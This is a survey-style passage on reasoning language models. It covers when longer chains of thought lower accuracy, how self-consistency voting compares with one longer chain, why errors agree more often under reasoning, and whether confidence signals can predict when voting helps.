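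A separate model sorted 4,842 of the lost answers by cause. Most came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and arithmetic errors were never the largest group. In one case the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring. Its own explanation said that herring would increase, a contradiction that a rule based only on the number of steps cannot detect.

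### Is length the cause or a symptom?

Zhou and colleagues wanted to show that forcing hadn't created the effect, so they looked at chains that the model had ended by itself. The model was right 71.9% of the time when it wrote under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it wrote over 12,000. This is very weak evidence that length causes errors because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the long chains came mostly from harder problems. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its long chains will be wrong far more often even if the extra tokens never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

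Comparing chains on the same question removes this problem. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues drew 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, and compared each chain with the average for its question. For most models, shorter chains were still more often right, especially on harder mathematics questions. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a similar result by Shrivastava and colleagues for AIME 2025. In 72% of the problems that had both right and wrong answers, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong.

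But even among answers to the same question, extra length can result from an error rather than cause it. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem, found the same pattern, and traced the long answers mostly to an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach. A chain that starts badly runs longer because the model makes repeated attempts to correct the mistake. Cutting such a chain short wouldn't help, because it never reached the right answer.

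Feng and colleagues therefore edited the chains. They took 240 chains that had ended wrong, found a branch of reasoning that the model had tried and given up, and had the model continue either with that branch in place, with it deleted, or with a short summary instead. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Model | Branch edited | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
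| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

This is among the best evidence that reasoning can do harm by staying in the chain, because each comparison keeps the question and all the earlier text the same. The model had already abandoned the branch, but its presence still made a right answer less likely. However, the evidence is about failed attempts, not length in general. All 240 chains had ended wrong, so their failed branches were probably worse than usual. In a chain that ends right, a failed attempt may have helped by ruling something out.

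Feng and colleagues also picked the chain with the smallest share of abandoned steps out of 64, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points compared with picking one at random. They call this causal evidence as well, but it only shows that abandoned steps are a good predictor of a wrong answer, not that they cause one.

### Tasks where more reasoning makes things worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to bring out the effect and compared reasoning lengths in two ways. They either asked the model for more or less reasoning, or let it reason freely, drew five answers per question and ranked them by length. Both methods compare answers to the same question, but only in the first did the researchers change the length themselves.

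In their simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to about 85–90% as the requested reasoning grew. With irrelevant Python code in place of the probabilities, it fell to about 80%. When asked to reason more, OpenAI's o3 held steady on the first version and improved on the second, so not all models share this weakness. In the chains that went wrong, the model often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distracting details.

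In another task, models predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little, and its errors grew. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

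On logic puzzles, the relationship between length and accuracy depended on how the length was set. When models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate for all three models that the paper examines in detail. Results were mixed when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered as the budget grew, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles. If length itself caused the errors, accuracy should have declined in both cases. It seems more likely that confusion made the chains longer, since the longest ones contained a lot of unfocused guessing and self-doubt.

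DeepSeek-R1 showed the same difference between the two measures on the fruit question. With five distracting details, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest of the five answers to 30% for the longest, but it did not fall this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined under both measures, so its results are stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

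*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking of five answers on other tasks. Longer answers did worse on every task when the prompt contained distracting material, but without it they did better on some tasks and worse on others. Gema and colleagues found no decline on GSM8K or three other arithmetic sets, so the results on their other tasks show that longer reasoning can do harm and suggest when, but not how often.

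### Accumulated errors and limited attention

One explanation is that each step risks an error, so errors build up over a long chain, as unsupported claims do. Yuyang Wu and colleagues combined this risk with the benefit of breaking a problem into easier steps. In their account, accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the risk per step also grows along the chain. A model finds earlier information through attention, a mechanism that weighs the previous tokens when it writes the next one. As the chain lengthens, they suggest, attention spreads more thinly and the model loses track of the current state of the problem. The error rate at step $d$ is then

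$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+c\,d.$$

They tested this on puzzles that require a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. For GPT-4o, they use an error rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. With those values, the formula predicts accuracy of about 77% on puzzles that need 10 moves, 34% at 30 and 10% at 50. GPT-4o scored 78% at 10 moves, 34% at 30 and under 10% beyond 50.

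The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fitted the values to this curve. A constant error rate of 3.5% would give 70%, 34% and 17%, which is also fairly close. The spreading of attention that they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they didn't measure the other part of the mechanism. They also varied the number of moves a puzzle needs, so longer chains went with harder puzzles, and the test can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. They limit the claim to tasks that require exact tracking, and expect ordinary arithmetic word problems to be short enough for reasoning to help.

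Neither account fully explains how a model loses a correct answer. Both describe chains in which each step depends on the one before, but once the model has worked out that Henry rode 25 miles, it doesn't need any later step to be correct. A later error matters only if the model acts on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that errors early in a chain carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases and late ones in 22.5%. In the other cases, the model corrected the error or reached its answer regardless. The difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of the error. Multiplying the risks of the steps therefore overstates the danger of a long chain, at least on tasks like these.

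### One long chain or many short ones

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a large token budget. It tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The first method added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue. The second used the same number of tokens to generate separate chains and took a vote on their answers.

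On GSM8K, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens and scored 82.2%. Adding "Wait" lengthened the chain to 1,100 tokens and raised the score to 87.3%, but by about 16,000 tokens the score had dropped to 70.3%, nearly 12 points below the normal chain's. Using about 16,000 tokens for separate chains instead, enough for about 40, raised accuracy by 10.1 points over the single normal chain.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers are points on a line, scattered around a centre at distance $D$ from the best answer. If the answers have variance $\sigma^2$ and the reward around the best answer has variance $\sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is

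$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

This is highest when $\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2=D^2$. A model that is off target gains from some extra scatter because a few more answers land near the right one, but with too much scatter, most answers land far from it. The answers became much more scattered as the program added "Wait", which fits this explanation. But a model that was getting confused would also give more scattered answers, and 25 and 40 miles aren't near or far from being right the way points on a line are. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion, which seems too strong for a rise from 82.2% to 87.3%.

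The comparison also puts the single chain at a disadvantage, since hardly anyone would force a model to write 40 times its natural length. At 1,100 tokens, the long chain used about as many tokens as three separate ones, and a vote among three might not have beaten it. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's medical test, where MedGemma 27B kept reflecting up to a moderate length, the single longer chain did slightly better than a vote among five.

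Lengthening chains and sampling more of them also have different effects. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested models on questions about images and found that explicit reasoning made each sample better, while extra samples gave a model more chances to include a right answer. It counted a question as solved if any sample was right, which is easier than getting the right answer to win a vote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that drawing more samples didn't reliably raise accuracy for most models on questions that depend on knowing facts. It did reduce false answers, but mainly because the models declined to answer more often.

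Voting avoids the harm of one overlong chain because each chain is generated independently and stops at its natural end. It can also recover some lost answers. Guan and colleagues found that, for the same model and question, the measured loss differed by an average of 10 points between chains, so a chain that switches away from the right answer may be outvoted by others that don't. If most chains switch to the same wrong answer, the vote will be wrong too. A fall in accuracy as one chain grows is therefore not evidence against voting. Bahuguna found that voting did harm on some questions, but the program added more chains without making any of them longer, so that result is not evidence against long chains.

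## Whether voting and elaborate prompts still help models trained to reason

Reasoning models often check their own work and start again within a single chain, which leaves fewer mistakes for prompting, voting or search to correct. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to outvote if the model makes them every time.

Qwen3, a family of open models, can answer with or without reasoning first. Comparing these two modes in the same model is a fairer test of whether voting still helps than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because separate models usually differ in size, training data and much else. Asaad Althoubi ran this test in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, and AIME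 and AMC, both American school mathematics competitions.

### How often wrong answers agree

To measure how far errors scatter, Althoubi used a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose eight chains answer the question about Henry's bike trip. Two give the correct answer, 25, while four give 40, one gives 35 and one gives 15, so 40 wins the vote. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to draw two of the six wrong answers in order, and 4 × 3 = 12 of them give 40 both times, so the index is 12/30, or 0.4. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the index would be zero and 25 would win with two votes.

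These are the averages over all questions with at least two wrong answers:

| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers agreed with each other more often when the models used reasoning. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in 1,000. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve two closely related models and the same questions, and four of the increases are too uncertain to count for much on their own. GPQA Diamond has three wrong options per question, so two random wrong answers would agree a third of the time.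 The models' wrong answers agreed far more often than that even without reasoning.

The two modes get different questions wrong, which complicates the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to each of 117 questions without reasoning but to only 25 with it, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore ran a more convincing comparison, using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, typically by about 0.12.

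Althoubi also counted how many different answers each mode produced on MATH-500. The 8B model produced 522 without reasoning and 339 with it. This is weaker evidence because the model was wrong in about 16% of samples without reasoning and 4% with it. With reasoning, it therefore had far fewer chances to produce a new wrong answer.

A plausible explanation for the agreement is that a model reasoning at length corrects random slips but not a misunderstanding of the question, which then remains in every chain. The experiment shows that the errors become more alike, but it doesn't establish why.

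### Why voting keeps its value

Agreement among wrong answers matters only when the right answer lacks a majority. If five of eight samples are right, the vote is right even if the other three agree. Reasoning makes such majorities more common. With the 8B model, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 11% to 3% on MATH-500, from 80% to 17% on AIME, and from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond. Across all ten comparisons, the average share fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

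That factor depends heavily on AIME and AMC, which together have only 173 questions but supply four of the ten comparisons. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the share fell by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Weighting every question equally gives a factor of about 2.2.

So reasoning has two opposite effects on voting. It reduces the number of questions on which a wrong answer can win, but it makes the wrong answers on those questions more likely to agree. The second effect should show up when only one to three of the eight samples are right, because the right answer can then win only if the wrong samples disagree with each other. In these votes, the right answer won 6.7% of the time with reasoning and 13.0% without for the 8B model, and 14.9% with reasoning and 20.1% without for the 32B model. These differences fit the explanation, but they rest on too few questions to be reliable, because the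 models seldom produced only one to three right samples when reasoning.

### Gains near the ceiling

Accuracy on MATH-500 seems at first to show that reasoning makes voting much less useful. Headroom in this table is the distance between single-sample accuracy and 100%:

| Model | One sample | Eight votes | Gain | Headroom | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, no reasoning | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 15.6 | 32% |
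| 8B, reasoning | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 5.2 | 31% |
| 32B, no reasoning | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 14.6 | 30% |
| 32B, reasoning | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 4.2 | 29% |

Voting removed just under a third of the 8B model's errors, both with and without reasoning. Of the 500 questions, the model got 78 wrong without reasoning, and voting reduced that by 25. With reasoning it got 26 wrong, and voting reduced that by eight. The gain in points is about three times larger without reasoning, but the model already scored 94.8% with reasoning, which left too little room for a 5.5-point gain from any method.

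Althoubi also tested four models outside the Qwen3 family, two Olmo-3-Think models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that don't. When these are included, the reasoning and non-reasoning groups both gain an average of 25% of their headroom on MATH-500. An earlier version of the paper treated the threefold difference in points as a real finding.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. If voting had fixed two more or two fewer of the 8B model's 26 errors, the share fixed would have been 38% or 23%. Comparing gains with headroom shows that voting still removes errors at a similar rate, but a user might also care about the total gain, and running eight reasoning chains per question on MATH-500 still adds only 1.6 points.

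Turning reasoning on was a much better use of compute than voting. On MATH-500, one reasoning chain from the 8B model averaged about 5,300 tokens and scored 94.8%. Eight chains with reasoning off took about 9,600 tokens, and their vote scored 89.4%. The 32B model showed the same pattern.

Voting added more on the harder benchmarks. For the four models with reasoning, voting over eight samples raised scores by an average of 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 4.7 and 3.5 points for the models without reasoning. Some of the AIME gain probably has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Between 6% and 9% of the reasoning samples on AIME had no usable answer, often because the chain hit the 32,768-token limit, and such outputs lower single-sample scores more than voting scores.

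These are all open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Their results are good evidence that voting can still help models trained to reason, but the gain could be quite different for a leading model.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Voting cannot correct an error that appears in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on science and trivia questions, using nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 15 samples per question and counted an error as repeated if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer.

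Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Voting can therefore correct a smaller share of a larger model's errors. None of these models was a reasoning model, the questions mostly tested knowledge, and the sampling temperature was a fairly low 0.5, which may have made repeated answers more common. Still, the pattern resembles Althoubi's, since in both cases improvement first removes the errors that vary between samples.

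A different model may not share the mistake. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. This suggests spending extra compute on a second model rather than on more samples from the first.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding found more overlap in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed, when about five would have been expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of the 12 they both missed, which could be chance.

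The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, while Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also allow fewer wrong answers than trivia questions do. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since all four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong.

Ding also tested whether samples agree on an option partly because of its position. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered 48 GPQA questions 50 times each with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. A model that knew the answer should have chosen the same content each time. The content of the most common answer stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared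 with 25% for an even spread.

The mini model's voting accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling. Avoiding D can't explain this by itself, because the right answers were evenly divided among the four letters before shuffling. With only 48 questions, some of the drop could be chance. The changes in which answer content the model chose are better evidence that 50 matching votes can reflect the order of the options. A program could reduce this problem by shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by content rather than letter, so that a preference for one position doesn't always favour the same answer.

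Neither GPT-4.1 model is a reasoning model. Answer position can't explain the rise in Althoubi's index on the mathematics questions either, since those questions have no answer options. The Claude models do reason internally, and Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. Opus may have reasoned very little in this test, though. The prompt asked for a direct answer, and Opus's votes were right only 58% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 63% on the full GPQA set with reasoning on.

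### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

In a 2025 Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the simplest addition to a prompt, an instruction to "think step by step". They asked eight models each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times with that instruction and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly. Three of the models were reasoning models, which can think before they answer under either instruction.

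The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini Flash 2.5. It also made responses take 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were not trained to reason, gained far more accuracy, at 13.5 and 11.7 points.

The instruction evidently made Gemini Flash 2.5 less dependable on questions it had been answering reliably, a change that average scores don't show. The share of questions it got right in all 25 trials fell by 13.1 points, or 26 questions, and the share it got right at least 90% of the time fell by 7.1 points. For someone who asks each question once, this means new errors. A vote would remove many of them, because a correct answer given in 22 of 25 trials still wins easily.

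Only o4-mini became significantly more consistent, with the share of questions it answered correctly in a majority of trials rising by 5.6 points. For that model, the prompt should also make a majority vote over many samples more accurate. The three models are well over a year old, and these effects may differ in size for current models, which adjust how long they reason.

The original form of chain-of-thought prompting, with worked examples, can do more damage. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models on GSM8K with between one and 16 examples. Mathstral is a model trained specially for mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong mathematics training, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that emphasis. None is a reasoning model in the current sense, but the first two write out their steps without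 an instruction to do so. For the prompts with examples, the table gives the best score with any number of them:

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from GSM8K | Examples the model wrote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Examples from GSM8K raised Llama's score by 13 points and lowered Mathstral's by almost ten. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model that already has its own way of reasoning by making it also imitate their style and format. The last column supports this, since examples in Mathstral's own style barely lowered its score. The short instruction still added about two points for both models with strong mathematics training.

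If a study of Mathstral uses chain-of-thought prompting with GSM8K examples as its baseline, the baseline score is almost ten points lower than it would be with the question alone.

### What the developers advise

The companies that make reasoning models mostly advise against prescribing the reasoning steps. OpenAI's older guide *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, says that "think step by step" is unnecessary for such models and can sometimes hinder them. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact steps matter. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers topics such as when the model should ask for clarification and how much it should test its code, but doesn't suggest a reasoning procedure.

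Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* likewise recommends starting with general instructions about the outcome. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a general request to think thoroughly over a plan written by hand, because the model's reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. It suggests step-by-step prompting as a fallback when thinking is off. Thinking is always on in several of Anthropic's top models, including Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

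Anthropic still recommends asking the model to check its answer against stated criteria before it finishes. But for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being told, Anthropic advises removing such instructions because they can lead to excessive checking that uses extra time and tokens.

The developers can test their models far more widely than outsiders can, and their advice agrees with the Wharton results. But these guides give almost no figures, so they don't show how much a bad prompt hurts performance or on which tasks.

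Settings now control much of what prompts used to control. OpenAI lets users choose a reasoning effort, which on some models ranges from none to "max", and Google Cloud and Anthropic offer similar controls. At least at OpenAI, self-consistency is now slightly harder to adjust, because programs that use GPT-6 models must leave out the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off. Developers can still run the same question several times and take a vote, but they can't use temperature to make the reasoning chains more varied.

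### Several chains or one longer chain

When a model has an effort setting, a user can use extra compute either to lengthen one chain of reasoning or to sample more chains. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mathematically compares a vote over N samples with one agent that thinks N times as long. Each approach has an error rate that more compute can't reduce, which for the vote is the rate at which the samples fail together. With enough compute, the approach with the lower limit has the lower error rate.

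Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, with 4 points from random slips and 6 from misunderstandings that every sample shares. Voting over many samples removes the slips but can't reduce the error rate below 6%, so thinking longer in a single chain is better only if it brings the error rate below that. In an example in the paper, voting is better when the correlation between the samples' failures is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking is better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning moves models towards the higher correlations, although the collision index measures agreement among wrong answers, not correlation between failures.

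Direct tests on difficult problems are scarce. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems that each involve several images, tested voting with up to 16 chains of at most 16,384 tokens. Scores were still rising at 16 chains, but each gain of roughly the same size required doubling the number of chains. For leading models, the clearer results come from easier tests, such as the law-school admission questions on which five votes raised GPT-5's score by 1.7 points. Branching has less support, since a wider beam brought no improvement in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, which included reasoning models.

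Some of the voting or search that users add around a model may now be built into the product. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, which is separate from the effort setting. According to OpenAI, this mode does more model work than the standard mode, combines that work into a final answer, and charges for all the tokens. This could mean that several chains of reasoning run in parallel, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain how the mode combines the work. There seems to be no published comparison of pro mode with an ordinary vote that uses the same number of tokens, so it is unclear whether users would get better results by running the vote themselves.

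OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to divide a task among subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work in parallel. This can save time on a large job, but it isn't self-consistency unless several subagents answer the same question. If each subagent handles a different part of the job, there are no alternative answers to vote on, so voting can't correct a mistake.

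## Whether harmful cases can be recognised in advance

Voting and search would be much safer if a program could predict which questions they help with. It could then run one chain on questions where a vote tends to make the answer worse, and use the extra compute on the rest. The prediction would have to take little compute and work without the right answer. For example, it could be based on how much a few samples agree or on the probability the model assigned to its own output.

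### What a perfect choice would gain

Bahuguna calculated how well models would score on GPQA Diamond with the best number of votes for each question, chosen from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 using the known answer. Qwen2.5-7B would score 48.6% and Llama-3-8B 44.0%, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% when every question gets 64 votes.

These scores are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to measure its accuracy. If 16 votes did well on a question by luck, he would choose 16 and count the luck as accuracy. After choosing on one half of the samples and scoring on the other, he now estimates the reachable gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen, down from 14, and 11 to 14 for Llama, down from 17. Even these gains require knowing the correct answers when choosing the number of votes.

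In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Wanrong Yang and colleagues use a simpler bound for choosing between the greedy answer and a vote of five. A perfect rule would vote only when this corrects a wrong greedy answer, so its score would be the greedy score plus the help rate. Always voting gives that sum minus the harm rate, so the perfect rule's advantage equals the harm rate. For the compressed Qwen on MATH-500, the perfect rule would score 12.5 + 4.0 = 16.5%, compared with 9.5% for always voting.

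A rule that never discards a correct greedy answer has to identify which greedy answers are correct. A program that could do this wouldn't need a vote, since it could check the five samples and return any correct one.

### Agreement and token probabilities

Bahuguna's agreement rule draws eight samples. If at least six agree, it returns their answer; otherwise it votes over 64 samples. The rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always voting, and no other setting he tried did meaningfully better.

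The rule could hardly have done much else. It chooses between a vote of eight and a vote of 64, and never falls back on a single sample. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer. So the rule saves about a third of the samples, but its flat accuracy says little about whether agreement can identify harmful questions. Bahuguna's breakdown of the questions by agreement is better evidence:

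| Samples that gave the winning answer | Qwen's vote right | Llama's vote right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a modestly good sign for Qwen but uninformative for Llama, though Llama's last row has only 35 questions. Bahuguna does not explain this failure. Althoubi's explanation, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, so they look like confident right ones. That may well be true of reasoning models, but neither of Bahuguna's models is one.

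Ding's larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a positive but weak link between agreement and a correct vote, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was generally higher on AIME, where a thousand answers are possible, than on four-option GPQA questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%.

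Bahuguna also tried entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. His rule drew four samples, returned their most common answer if average entropy was low, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. On the 151 held-out questions, the rule scored within 0.1 points of always voting, even though he had picked the threshold on those same questions. He convincingly attributes the failure to the length of the chains, which averaged 602 tokens. Only one of those tokens was the answer, so average entropy mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

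He therefore measured the log-probability of the chosen answer letter minus that of the next-best letter, but this margin was nearly always very high. Even samples that disagreed with the winning answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Across the whole benchmark, 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones had a margin above 10. A vote, however, has to choose between samples for the same question, and among those he detected no difference in margin between right and wrong samples.

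Bahuguna thinks the chain has settled the answer before the model writes the letter. If a chain about Henry's bike trip has just computed 60 − 20 = 40, the model will write 40 with near certainty, whether or not that is correct. He inferred this from the margins without observing it directly. He also didn't build a voting rule from the margin, so a more complicated use of the margin might still work.

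### Counting confident votes for more

A program can also vote on every question but give some chains more weight. If chain $i$ gives answer $a_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the total for answer $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a].$$

If three chains answer 40 with weight 0.5 each and two answer 25 with weight 0.9 each, a plain vote returns 40. A weighted vote returns 25, because the weights for 25 total 1.8 and those for 40 total 1.5.

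Althoubi tested seven weighted-voting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, or 280 combinations, with eight samples per question. No combination was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

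Correcting for 280 tests makes a small real gain very hard to detect. The average differences were slightly positive, about 0.15 points on the 500-question benchmark and 0.6 on the 90-question one, so weighting may help a little, but not enough to prevent much of the harm.

Althoubi didn't test dropping chains altogether, which is a stronger intervention. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, drew 512 chains per question and measured confidence from the model's token probabilities. Weighting chains by their average confidence changed the score by at most 0.4 points in the 14 comparisons in their main table. But keeping only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence near the end, and weighting those, raised a DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, and GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025.

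But the same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. It raised 11 of the 14 scores and lowered three. The mathematics sets have about 30 problems each, so even the 14-point gain is only about four problems. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) used one set of questions to choose how many chains to keep and a separate set for scoring. With 160 votes, filtering added about half a point in three of four pools of answers. It added nothing in the fourth, where the errors were most alike and a plain vote most needs improvement.

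A confidence rule that works for one model may also fail for another. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability at the answer token raised the estimated chance of a correct answer with reasoning off, but lowered it with reasoning on. The combination did no better than agreement alone on benchmarks he hadn't used for fitting. Other work has had small successes. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano state its confidence along with each answer, and weighting the votes by that confidence beat a plain vote on eight classification tasks.

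### Rerunning the end of a chain

The most promising signal so far requires generating extra text. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off each reasoning chain three quarters of the way through, had the model finish it again, and gave more weight to answers it reached again. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks. On olympiad science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated right answers 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%.

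To see why this could rescue a vote, suppose only two answers are possible and the right one has probability $\pi$. If the second ending changes the answer, each answer has appeared once and the two cancel. Only repeated answers affect the result, so the right answer wins a large enough vote when

$$0.660\,\pi > 0.223\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi > 25.3\%.$$

A plain vote would need $\pi$ above 50%. The real threshold is probably higher than 25%, because right answers recur less often on harder questions, where $\pi$ is low. Still, this is one of the few methods here that could select a right answer that a plain vote would reject.

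In 15 of 20 settings, Iwase and colleagues' signal was better than the others they compared at separating right from wrong chains for the same question. It also needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach 99% of voting's maximum gain over a single sample. This comparison favours the new method, because the last part of voting's gain takes a very large number of tokens. On the olympiad science questions, voting with GPT-OSS-120B needed about 2.5 million tokens per question to reach 99% of the gain, but only 45,000 to reach three quarters of it. At that earlier point, the new method saved only about a third of the tokens.

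### Rules that mostly save compute

Some programs adjust the number of samples based on the votes so far. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the Adaptive-Consistency rule, which compares the $v_1$ votes for the leading answer with the $v_2$ votes for the runner-up. It models the leader's true share of those votes with a Beta$(v_1+1, v_2+1)$ distribution, and stops sampling once that share is very likely to be above one half. The probability of this is $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%, at four votes to none, and 89.1% at four to one. With a 95% threshold, sampling would stop if the first four samples agreed.

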